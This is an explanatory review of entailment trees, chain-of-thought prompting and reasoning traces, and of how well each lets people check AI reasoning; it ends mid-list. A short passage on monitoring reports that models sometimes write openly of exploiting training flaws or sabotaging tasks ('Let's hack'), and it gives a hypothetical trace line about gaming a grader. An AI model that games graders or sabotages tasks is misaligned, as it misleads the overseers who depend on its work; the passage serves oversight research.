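# Entailment trees after chain-of-thought: what became of explicit proof structure and whether it still helps people check AI reasoning

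## What entailment trees, chains of thought and reasoning traces are

An entailment tree is a proof written in ordinary sentences. Its leaves are premises, its inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and its root is the claim being proved. Each conclusion is linked to the particular statements it follows from. Researchers in natural language processing began using entailment trees around 2021 so that question-answering systems could explain their answers. They soon came to favor chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps in free prose before it answers, and later models that write very long chains of this kind.

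Entailment trees, chains of thought and reasoning traces are all forms of what *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls externalized reasoning: explicit intermediate steps, in text, symbols or tool logs, that an observer can inspect, check or reuse. They differ in how much work they leave to the checker, the person or model that judges the reasoning. This matters because the checker is usually less capable than the model that wrote the reasoning.

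### Entailment

Premises entail a conclusion if a person would normally infer it from them. This idea comes from a series of contests, begun in 2005, in which programs had to decide whether one piece of text follows from another. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, gives the standard definition: a text T entails a hypothesis H if a human reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, but T does not entail H if that knowledge alone is enough to establish H.

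Textual entailment differs from logical implication. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues consider the definitions that logic offers and reject each of them. One is strict implication, under which P implies Q if P cannot be true while Q is false. By that definition, a contradiction implies every sentence, and a handful of axioms implies theorems that no ordinary reader could derive from them. The definition also excludes inferences that everybody makes. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country.

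Korman and colleagues also criticize the standard definition. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most probably lost, but that he lost doesn't follow from the text. Few people who read that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath will infer that he has no morbid fear of bathing, though this clearly follows. Korman and colleagues propose asking instead whether a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring H from T, and dropping the "most probably".

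Entailment in this sense depends on the audience, since a chemist may justifiably infer things from a sentence that a layman may not. It is also non-monotonic, meaning that an extra sentence can cancel it. For example, "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible until the reader learns that he has forgotten to set his alarm again. Most important for proofs, entailment is not transitive. The last line of a hundred-step proof may not follow from the first for any normal reader, even if each line follows obviously from the one before. Intermediate conclusions break the proof into steps a reader can follow.

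### Trees and EntailmentBank

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, write a tree as T = (h, L, E, S), where h is the hypothesis at the root, L the set of leaves, E the set of intermediate conclusions and S the list of entailment steps. Each step draws one conclusion from some sentences, such as l₁ ∧ l₂ ⇒ e₁. A later step can use e₁ as a premise, as in l₃ ∧ e₁ ⇒ h. The tree is valid if every node above the leaves follows from its immediate children.

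A premise link shows that one step uses an earlier step as a premise. Steps joined by these links form a dependency graph, in which every link points from an earlier step to a later one. A tree is the simple case in which each intermediate conclusion is used by only one later step. The links make step checking possible, because the checker can take one step at a time and look only at the two or three premises that step uses.

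*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of multistep entailment trees. It contains 1,840 trees with a total of 5,881 steps. The questions come from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, and most of the premises come from WorldTree, a collection of science and general-knowledge facts for the same level.

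Three trained annotators, graduates and undergraduates, wrote the trees with a drag-and-drop tool. For each question, the tool showed a ranked pool of facts that might be relevant. The annotator labelled the useful ones on a worksheet, combined the lowest leaves into an intermediate conclusion, and worked upwards until a sentence answered the question. If the pool lacked a needed fact, the annotator added it. A different author then reviewed the steps. Each question took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours, which helps to explain why it covers fewer than a quarter of ARC's 7,787 questions.

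Annotators were instructed to make one inference per step, such as classifying something, joining two facts or applying a single rule. A typical step uses "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and the fact that reflective objects reflect light to conclude that mirrors reflect light. Annotators were also instructed to include everything a young child would need to know to answer the question. Despite this detail, the trees are small, averaging 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. Half have only one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

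One argument can have several valid trees. For example, three premises may lead to the conclusion in one step, or two of them may first yield an intermediate conclusion that then combines with the third. This complicates automatic scoring, because a valid tree can fail to match the annotator's. People also disagree about what needs to be stated. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that EntailmentBank treats the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, while a later dataset does not.

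Deciding whether a step holds at all is a more serious difficulty. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that the lack of a clear protocol for this had held the field back. Earlier projects had asked annotators little more than whether the reasoning goes wrong, and in two such datasets raw agreement was 70% and 61%. Weir and colleagues instead used three criteria from informal logic: whether each premise is relevant, whether it is acceptable, and whether the premises together suffice. They scored each criterion on a five-point scale, with more than 30 written conditions to determine the sufficiency score. Raw agreement rose to 79%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from at most 0.34 to 0.53. That is still modest, and the annotators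 were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the conditions together.

One of their examples is a bad step from outside mathematics. Its conclusion is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include widening, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. The premises and conclusion are all true, but nothing connects erosion to the widening, and the step scored two out of five.

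### The open refrigerator

A small problem makes the forms easier to compare. Does an open refrigerator cool a closed, insulated kitchen? As an entailment tree, the answer looks like this:

- **Premise 1:** A refrigerator takes heat from the air inside it and releases it into the room.
- **Premise 2:** With the door open, the air inside is the room's air.
- **Premise 3:** The motor adds heat made from electricity.
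- **From premises 1 and 2:** The heat taken from the room returns to it.
- **From that conclusion and premise 3:** The room warms.

A checker can test the first step without thinking about motors, and the second without thinking about where the cold air goes. The second step has a gap, because the room warms only if the extra heat stays in it, and no premise states that the kitchen is closed and insulated. That fact is in the question, which Weir and colleagues allow as context when they judge a step, but a stricter checker would want it as a fourth premise. Either way, the gap is easy to find because the step's premises are listed.

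The conclusion is also non-monotonic, meaning that additional information can overturn it. If the refrigerator is full of frozen food and the question concerns the first few minutes, the air in the room may well cool before it warms.

### Chains of thought and reasoning traces

A chain of thought has no such format. Lee and Hockenmaier divide this kind of output into a query, the reasoning and an answer, and any finer division is up to the evaluator. Some evaluators split the text at sentences, some split it at blank lines, and some have a language model split it, so a "step" can be almost any size.

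At first, people obtained chains of thought by prompting ordinary language models to write out their reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training rewards the final answer and does not directly reward the chain of thought. Training changes the chain of thought only insofar as the change helps the model reach answers that score well, so the chain of thought is under less pressure than the answer to look helpful or harmless.

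Korbak and colleagues also explain why a model can need the text to reason. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a stack of layers in one direction. A late result can return to the early layers only if the model writes it out as text and reads it in again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. The text may still omit relevant reasoning that stays inside the layers.

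The full chain of thought of a reasoning model, with its false starts, checks and changes of plan, is a reasoning trace. A trace for the refrigerator problem might run as follows (real ones are usually far longer):

1. The question is whether an open refrigerator cools a closed, insulated kitchen.
2. Cold air comes out of the open door, so the kitchen cools.
3. Wait, the heat has to go somewhere.
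4. A refrigerator takes heat from the air inside it and releases it into the room.
5. With the door open, the air inside is the room's air.
6. So the heat taken from the room returns to it.
7. The motor adds heat made from electricity.
8. So the room warms.

Lines 4 to 8 contain the whole tree, but the trace has no premise links. The reader has to work out that line 6 uses lines 4 and 5, and that line 8 uses lines 6 and 7. The reader must also notice that the model has abandoned line 2. Only the word "wait" signals this, and no line states that the kitchen does not cool after all. This is easy in eight lines but may be most of the work in a trace of many pages, and researchers have built methods to recover the links automatically. Unlike the tree, the trace shows that the model first reached the tempting wrong answer and then dropped it.

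### What a checker may want to know

The refrigerator argument is sound if its premises are true and each conclusion follows from them. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the final answer. They want mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and they count a judge with a rubric as weaker evidence. No mechanical check exists for the refrigerator argument, or for most reasoning outside mathematics and code. A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark in which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems rested on invalid reasoning.

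Someone worried about misbehaviour instead wants to know whether the text reveals what the model intends. Suppose the trace had a ninth line: "The grader only looks at the last word, so no need to check this." The argument about heat would be just as sound, but the checker would have learned something important about the model. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task often say so openly, with phrases like "Let's hack". Such a line need not be a premise of anything, so a tidy proof tree would probably leave it out.

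A trace's monitorability is how well a checker can use it to predict the model behaviour being checked. It depends partly on legibility, or how easily the checker can read and follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility inexpensively by having a capable language model rate the text with a fixed prompt.

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. A model that had seen the refrigerator puzzle in training might recall "it warms" and write all eight lines without using them to reach the answer. The argument would be sound, but the trace would be unfaithful. A model that stopped at line 2 and answered "it cools" would be wrong, though its trace might be perfectly faithful. Nwadike and colleagues describe testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether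 the answer changes. If it hardly ever does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model got there. The term causes confusion because, as Lee and Hockenmaier note, many papers use "faithful" for text that is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to soundness.

Researchers and developers have four broad options for handling a model's reasoning. They can rely on free-form reasoning, letting the model write whatever helps it and judging it mainly by its answers. They can have the model write an explicit proof tree that shows the premises for every conclusion. They can let the model reason freely and then recover the premise links from the finished text, so that a checker can still go step by step. Or they can monitor the trace, with a person or an automated system reading it for signs of misbehaviour without trying to turn it into a proof.

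## The case for free-form reasoning: why it displaced entailment trees after 2022

Free-form reasoning is now the usual choice, but EntailmentBank introduced entailment trees shortly before chain-of-thought prompting arrived in January 2022. The models of those years were far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show what researchers were choosing between.

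### Training models to write trees

Dalvi and colleagues released EntailmentBank together with EntailmentWriter, a model that generates trees. They built it by fine-tuning T5, a general-purpose language model with up to 11 billion parameters, on 1,313 of their hand-built trees. EntailmentWriter outputs each tree as a line of text showing which premises combine. For the hypothesis that eruptions can cause plants to die, the line first joins two premises to conclude "Eruptions block sunlight", then joins that conclusion to a third premise to reach the hypothesis.

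EntailmentWriter was given the correct answer to a question, rephrased as a statement, and had to show how the statement follows from premises. It did not answer questions itself. Dalvi and colleagues set this task at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the input held exactly the premises of the annotator's tree, so the model only had to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions. The middle level added irrelevant sentences until there were 30 in all. At the hardest, a retrieval program picked 25 facts for the model from a corpus of about 11,000.

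EntailmentWriter produced a fully correct tree for 35.3% of questions in the easiest setting, 25.6% in the middle one and 2.9% in the hardest. These figures somewhat understate its accuracy, because a tree counted only if its leaves, structure and intermediate conclusions all matched the annotator's, allowing for paraphrase. In a sample of 50 trees from the easiest setting, human judges accepted 58%, while about 36% passed the automatic match.

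Finding the premises and combining them were separate problems. In the middle setting, EntailmentWriter chose exactly the right premises for nearly half the trees but got all the steps right for only 28%. In the hardest setting, the retrieval program found on average only two thirds of the premises a tree needed, so the model could not have built many of the trees correctly.

Ribeiro and colleagues addressed the retrieval problem with IRGR (Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner), which writes one step at a time and searches the corpus again after each step, using its latest conclusion as part of the query. This helps because premises deep in a tree often share few words with the hypothesis. For example, explaining why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack requires the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which a search for astronauts and oxygen is unlikely to find.

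With a model about a tenth the size of the largest EntailmentWriter, IRGR raised the share of fully correct trees in the hardest setting from 2.9% to 11.5%. Most of the improvement came from better searching for premises. When Ribeiro and colleagues supplied the premises, IRGR and an EntailmentWriter of the same size scored about the same, at 32.1% and 33.5% in the easiest setting and 21.8% and 20.9% in the middle one. IRGR never produced a fully correct tree of more than four steps, or of more than two steps when it had to find its own premises.

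### Entailer and its tie with direct answering

A system that explains answers it is given can't compete on accuracy. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) used trees to choose the answer. It turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a hypothesis, tries to prove each one, and picks the option with the best proof. It also writes its own premises, so it needs no corpus.

Entailer works backwards from the hypothesis. The model proposes premises that would entail it, and then answers two further questions with a score between 0 and 1: is each premise true, and does the hypothesis follow from the premises? If s(pᵢ) is the score of premise pᵢ and sₑ is the score of the entailment, the proof of a statement N scores

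s_proof(N) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × sₑ

The model also scores N directly, without a proof. N's overall score is the higher of the direct score and the proof score, and Entailer keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the direct score. Entailer then tries to prove the premises the same way, up to three levels deep.

In one of the paper's examples, the model gives an uncertain score to the statement that a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high scores to the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Suppose the statement's direct score is 0.60, the premises score 0.95 and 0.98, and the entailment scores 0.97. The proof then scores about 0.90, so Entailer keeps the proof. A proof adds little for a fact that the model already scores highly, such as Jupiter being the largest planet in the solar system.

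Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on OpenBookQA and QuaRTz, two sets of multiple-choice questions that typically require more than one inference. In its best configuration, Entailer answered 75.2% and 75.4% correctly. The same model answering directly scored 75.2% and 74.1%, which is not a significant difference. Choosing the answer with the higher confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

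Tafjord and colleagues considered this a good result because users got a proof with no loss of accuracy. It was less attractive to anyone who mainly wanted better answers. Entailer took about six minutes to answer a four-option question when it built proofs three levels deep, and it also needed extra training data. EntailmentBank contains only good steps, so crowdworkers labelled the premises and inferences of 3,673 more proofs, with at least three workers on each, to give the model examples of bad steps.

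### Prompting for a chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got their results without training a model. They put worked examples, usually eight, before the question. Each example contained a question, reasoning in ordinary prose and an answer, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning the same way. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water, so it would float.

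That is almost an entailment tree. An EntailmentBank annotator would have added the premise that things less dense than water float and marked which statements led to the conclusion. Most readers would not notice that the prose omits both.

The largest gains were in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with eight examples that included a chain of thought. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

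Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the prose itself. They had the model write only an equation before the answer, a row of dots as long as that equation, or the reasoning after the answer. None of these helped much on GSM8K. The result with dots suggests that the gain did not come simply from more computation, and the result with the reasoning placed last suggests that it did not come simply from recalling relevant knowledge. The model seems to have needed the intermediate results in words before answering.

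A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the answer. A version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multistep arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but the added sentence produced much of the gain and required no knowledge of the task.

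A researcher deciding what to work on in late 2022 would have noticed that PaLM scored 91.0% on OpenBookQA with prompted reasoning. Tafjord and colleagues cited that result in their paper on Entailer, which scored 75.2%. The comparison was uneven because PaLM had nearly 50 times as many parameters, saw worked examples, and was used with a method that combined the results of several prompts. However, GPT-3, also many times larger than Entailer, had scored only 65.4% with examples but no reasoning.

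### Rewarding the final answer

Prompting could only draw out what a model had already learned. Developers then began training models on their own chains of thought. The best-known public account of this is DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company released in January 2025.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from an ordinary language model and using no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program scored them by fixed rules, without anyone labelling the individual steps. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer or, on programming problems, for code that passed its tests. It also earned reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

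Training then made each attempt more or less likely, depending on how it compared with the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole text of an attempt, so a false start, a lucky guess and a sound inference all become more likely if the attempt ends with the right answer.

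For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and on a wider range of tasks afterwards. The company also reported trying to reward individual steps. It found that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and that a model trained to judge steps can end up rewarding text that merely exploits its weaknesses.

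### Why trees lost ground

The best argument for free-form reasoning is that a model needs to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, while an entailment tree is there to help the reader. A model that has to spell out every premise while it is still solving the problem is doing two jobs at once. On this view, developers should let the model reason in whatever form suits it and spend their effort on checking the answer. A tree is also a weaker guarantee than the word "proof" suggests. Weir and colleagues found that their annotators agreed only moderately on whether a step holds.

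This argument explains why someone might prefer prose today, but it may not explain why free-form reasoning displaced entailment trees after 2022. Some possible causes of that shift are better supported than others.

The cost of hand-built reasoning is a well-documented part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues give the expense of creating large, high-quality sets of worked reasoning as a reason for trying prompts instead. Writing eight examples cost almost nothing compared with the paid hours that went into EntailmentBank. But cost explains only why researchers stopped building large training sets. Eight trees would also have fitted into a prompt, so cost alone doesn't explain why the examples were in prose.

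The early tree systems' reliance on a fixed corpus is a weak explanation for the decline of entailment trees, because trees never needed one. The corpus did limit those systems, which had to find their premises in it, whereas a chain of thought can use any fact the model has learned. EntailmentWriter's score fell from 25.6% to 2.9% when it had to work from the corpus. But Entailer wrote its own premises in 2022, and Dalvi and colleagues had already trained a version of EntailmentWriter that invented every sentence in the tree. They judged about 35% of a sample of its trees on general questions to be valid and informative. Without the corpus, however, people checking a tree can no longer assume that its premises come from a trusted source.

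EntailmentWriter received the correct answer as input, so only its tree could be scored. Chain-of-thought papers reported the share of correct answers, which a program can compute for any benchmark with an answer key. A new prompting method could quickly show progress on dozens of existing datasets, while a new tree generator needed annotated trees and was scored by a method that rejected many valid ones. This difference very likely drew researchers away from entailment trees, though that is an inference. For the same reason, one would expect a cool reception for a system like Entailer, whose only advantage over direct answering was something accuracy doesn't measure.

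Trees and prose were never compared on equal terms in this period, because the models differed in size. The tree systems used T5 models with at most 11 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than without it. So the best prose results came from models that the tree builders weren't using, and some of the apparent advantage of prose may come from PaLM being a better model than T5. A fair test would give one large model the same examples twice, once as prose and once as trees. Research on tree generation since 2024 is better placed to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model.

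DeepSeek has explained why it rewarded answers, which requires no labelled steps, and gave up on rewarding steps. That decision came too late to explain a shift that began in 2022, but it helps explain why entailment trees did not return when developers began training models to reason. Rewarding answers doesn't rule out structure, though. R1-Zero earned part of its reward for following a format, and a developer could in principle reward a model for listing its premises in the same way. Experiments would have to show how much accuracy, if any, would be lost.

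An entailment tree contains only what supports its root, so it has no place to record an approach that the model tried and abandoned after finding a contradiction. This seems like a serious mismatch with reasoning models, whose traces are full of abandoned attempts, but the argument rests on the form of a tree and not on an experiment. It also doesn't fit the examples that Wei and colleagues used in 2022, which run straight from question to answer and would have made good trees. Search can also be combined with trees. For the top step of a proof, Entailer generated six candidate sets of premises and kept the best, and it discarded expansions that failed to raise the score. A program outside the tree did this searching, and the user saw only the winning proof. A tree may therefore still be a good way to report what a search found, even if it is a poor place to do the searching.

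The ease of prompting and of scoring answers, together with very large models, seems enough to explain the shift to free-form reasoning in 2022 and 2023. Reinforcement learning on final answers then entrenched it.

### The evidence outside mathematics

GSM8K consists of math problems, while EntailmentBank's questions cover science topics such as mirrors, astronauts and erosion. If chain of thought replaced trees because it produces better reasoning, it should improve results on questions like these too.

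The early results were mixed. With a chain of thought, PaLM improved from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require the model to work out the necessary steps for itself, and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. For example, a sentence in which João Moutinho catches a pass in the NFC championship is implausible because Moutinho plays soccer and the championship belongs to American football. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, PaLM gained less than two points, and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on either of the commonsense datasets they tested.

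Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

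Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, supported the same conclusion. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

The experiments found that chain of thought made little or no difference on ARC, the source of EntailmentBank's questions. So prose reasoning did not displace entailment trees on these questions by producing better answers than models gave without reasoning. This makes Entailer's tie with direct answering on similar science questions look less like a defect of trees. Neither kind of written reasoning seems to have helped much with short questions that a model could mostly answer from what it knew. Strong models may also have had little room left to improve on ARC, which would hide any benefit.

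To find out why the gains cluster in this way, Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out. The plan was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of formal statements for logic. Answering directly from the plan gave only part of the benefit. Most of it came from working through the plan step by step, which a Python interpreter or theorem prover usually did better than the model. They conclude that chain of thought helps when there is a lot to compute and keep track of. The everyday questions require no such computation, and there is no external solver for them.

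There are exceptions outside mathematics and logic. Chain of thought helped most consistently on MMLU, followed by StrategyQA, where it improved results for ten of the 14 models, and MuSR, where it did so for six. StrategyQA and MuSR both deliberately require several steps. MuSR includes murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity. The model must establish each of these from clues in a story, so the reasoning forms an entailment tree with three branches. Requiring several steps may be necessary for a gain, but it is evidently not sufficient, since MuSiQue, whose questions also require several linked facts, showed no overall improvement.

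These results concern prompting and don't show what reasoning models can do. Sprague and colleagues suggested moving on to models more heavily fine-tuned for chain of thought, which is roughly what happened. A different form of the doubt applies to those models, because reinforcement learning of R1-Zero's kind requires answers that a program can check and so draws mainly on mathematics, code and similar problems. Habits learned there, such as checking a result or trying another approach, may well help with a legal or medical question. Testing this would require running the same model on such questions with and without its trace, preferably with the same amount of computation each way.

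### Accuracy and checkability

The case for free-form reasoning is strong when a developer can check the answers independently. A program can run the code or compare the number with a known solution, and a muddled trace does little harm if the result is right. In other domains, a checker often has no independent way to test the answer and must rely on the reasoning. The evidence for free-form reasoning therefore tends to be strongest where checkers have the least need to read the reasoning.

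Better accuracy does not make the text a better argument either. Wei and colleagues warned that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be correct, even when the answer is right. They read 50 of one model's chains that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found only two unsound, but these were short, grade-school problems. The ProcessBench results for olympiad problems were far worse. Chains can also be reasonable when accuracy falls. Kojima and colleagues' prompt lowered the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 64.6%, yet many of the chains they read were logical, or wrong in ways a person could easily follow.

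Tafjord and colleagues asked six annotators to compare the reasoning in Entailer's one-step proofs with that in explanations from Macaw, another question-answering system, for 100 questions that had been answered correctly. The annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations, and they preferred Entailer's by 57% to 23%. They came from the researchers' own institute but did not know which system had written which text. Macaw's explanations were not chains of thought, so we can't tell from this study how trees compare with the prose that replaced them.

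On 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, Entailer chose a wrong answer where direct answering had chosen the right one. A third of these errors came from a false premise. In one, Entailer concluded that plants grow closer together in a desert from the premises that deserts contain little water and that plants crowd together to conserve water when it is scarce. The second premise is false, and a reader who knows a little about deserts can see that at once. Direct answering got the question right but gave the reader no reasoning to check.

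## The case for writing the proof tree explicitly

Entailer's mistake about desert plants was easy to catch because the proof stated its false premise. Supporters of explicit structure want newer models to state their premises too, and to mark which ones each conclusion uses, so that the checker does not have to work out the connections. From 2022 onwards, some researchers tried to achieve this through prompting, which needed only a handful of worked examples.

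### Selecting premises before each inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) addresses a weakness in DeepMind's Gopher models. The models were fairly good at drawing one conclusion from a few sentences, but they got worse when they had to combine several steps or ignore irrelevant facts. Selection-Inference asks for one step at a time and calls the model twice for each step. In the first call, the model sees the question and all the available facts, and selects a few of the facts. In the second, it sees only the selected facts, not the question, and draws one conclusion from them. A program adds that conclusion to the available facts, repeats the cycle a fixed number of times, and takes the last conclusion as the answer.

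One puzzle asks what color Greg is. The facts include that Greg and Brian are lions and that Brian is white. The model first selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion to infer that Greg is white. Because the selected facts are listed, a reader can see at once that the argument generalizes from a single lion.

When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. They then had the model score each available fact and the program pick the highest-scoring one, so that only available facts could be selected. They call the resulting trace causal because the call that draws the inference receives only the selected facts. If a model writes a whole tree in one pass, the tree's links may not match what produced the answer.

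On ten sets of short logic puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 58.75% correctly with Selection-Inference and 41.32% with a chain of thought. A model 40 times larger scored 44.03% with a chain of thought. The small model's score of 2.94% when answering directly is misleading because an answer counted only if its wording matched exactly. When it could choose from a list of options, it scored 57.31% without writing any reasoning.

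Creswell and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on puzzles with known proofs. Given the right facts, it soon drew the right conclusion more than 99% of the time. Choosing the facts remained harder, especially at the start of a long proof, where a good choice requires planning. The puzzles also supplied every fact the model needed, unlike most questions about law or medicine.

### Citing premises by number

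A model can also write all its steps in one go and label the premises. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a format for this called Natural Program. The model lists the facts in the question as numbered statements, then numbers each reasoning step and cites the statements it uses, so step 5 might begin "by #1 and #3". To check a step, a program gives a model only that step and the statements it cites, and asks whether the step follows.

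Ling and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo both to write the reasoning and to check it. Their six datasets covered arithmetic, harder mathematics, dates and a letter puzzle, and they collected 50 sound and 50 flawed examples for each. When the model checked an ordinary chain of thought all at once, it accepted 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. With Natural Program, it accepted 85% of the sound chains and caught 54% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 69%.

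Those two tests used different chains, so the format might have helped in other ways. A tighter comparison kept the format and changed only which earlier statements the checker was given. Accuracy was 57% with all of them and 69% with only the cited ones, so the premise links themselves were useful. The links made no difference on the letter puzzle, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

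In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly answered 0.46 inches but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. Natural Program alone was at least as accurate as ordinary chain of thought on many of the tasks, but discarding the rejected reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, partly because it removed correct answers with faulty support. Ling and colleagues accept this loss and suggest that a system should answer "unknown" if repeated attempts produce no rigorous argument.

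Step checking misses some errors. Another problem gives Melanie 10 quarters and 17 pennies, adds more pennies, and asks how many pennies she has. The model converted the quarters into pennies and based its later steps on that misreading, and the checker did not catch it. This kind of ambiguity is common in ordinary language, so it is likely to be a bigger problem outside mathematics.

GPT-3.5-turbo is also a very weak checker by current standards, and a stronger one may benefit less from the links. Later methods still check each step against its own premises. One of them, PARC, adds the links after the model has finished reasoning.

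### Newer models on EntailmentBank

Newer models still do poorly at writing entailment trees, at least by EntailmentBank's standard. In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) tested several of them in the easiest of the dataset's three settings, where the model receives the correct answer and exactly the premises in the annotator's tree. The test set has 340 questions.

Gupta first prompted four models in different ways. Some prompts contained two example trees, and some added an explanation of each step. Others added templates for common inferences, such as the rule that a specific thing has the properties of its general kind. Gupta then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on EntailmentBank's training trees and on copies with reordered premises or paraphrased sentences.

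The last stage was reinforcement learning with the group comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model wrote four trees for each question and earned reward for trees that resembled the annotator's, had the right number of steps and reused their intermediate conclusions. The table gives each model's best result, with two older systems for comparison. FRVA is a 2024 system that verifies facts and steps as it builds a tree.

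| System | Method | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt with two example trees | 9.7% |
| o4-mini | Prompt with inference templates | 22.4% |
| Phi-4 | Prompt with inference templates | 27.4% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Prompt with explained steps | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 37.9% |
| EntailmentWriter (2021) | Fine-tuning | 35.3% |
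| FRVA (2024) | Fine-tuning with verification | 40.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting, but reinforcement learning added just two correct trees out of 340, and more training of this kind made the results worse. The score has risen by only about five points since 2021. Gupta's best model used exactly the right premises in 95% of its trees but got all the steps right in only 42%.

Some of this apparent stagnation probably comes from the scoring. A tree still has to match the annotator's, and human judges in 2021 accepted many trees that didn't. Gupta also found plausible trees that lost marks for having a different structure, along with real errors such as invented intermediate conclusions. The scoring also favors fine-tuned models, which were trained on over a thousand trees and can learn the annotators' habits. A model prompted with two examples may write a sound tree with a different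 structure and get no credit. None of the prompted models is close to the strongest models of 2026 either, so these scores don't show how well a leading model would do.

### Checking and repairing a tree with a theorem prover

A theorem prover, a program that tests whether a statement follows from others by the rules of formal logic, can judge a tree without comparing it to an annotator's. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose-and-Formalise*, built a system called LLM-TP Tree around one. It works as follows:

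1. A language model receives the premises and the hypothesis and builds an entailment tree, writing the intermediate conclusions itself.
2. The model splits the sentences into the smallest claims they contain. A smaller model filters out claims that the original sentence does not entail.
3. The language model translates the claims into formal logic in stages. It fills in the things involved, then the events, then the part that each thing plays in each event.
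4. Starting with the lowest step, the prover takes the claims in the premises as given and tries to prove every claim in the conclusion.
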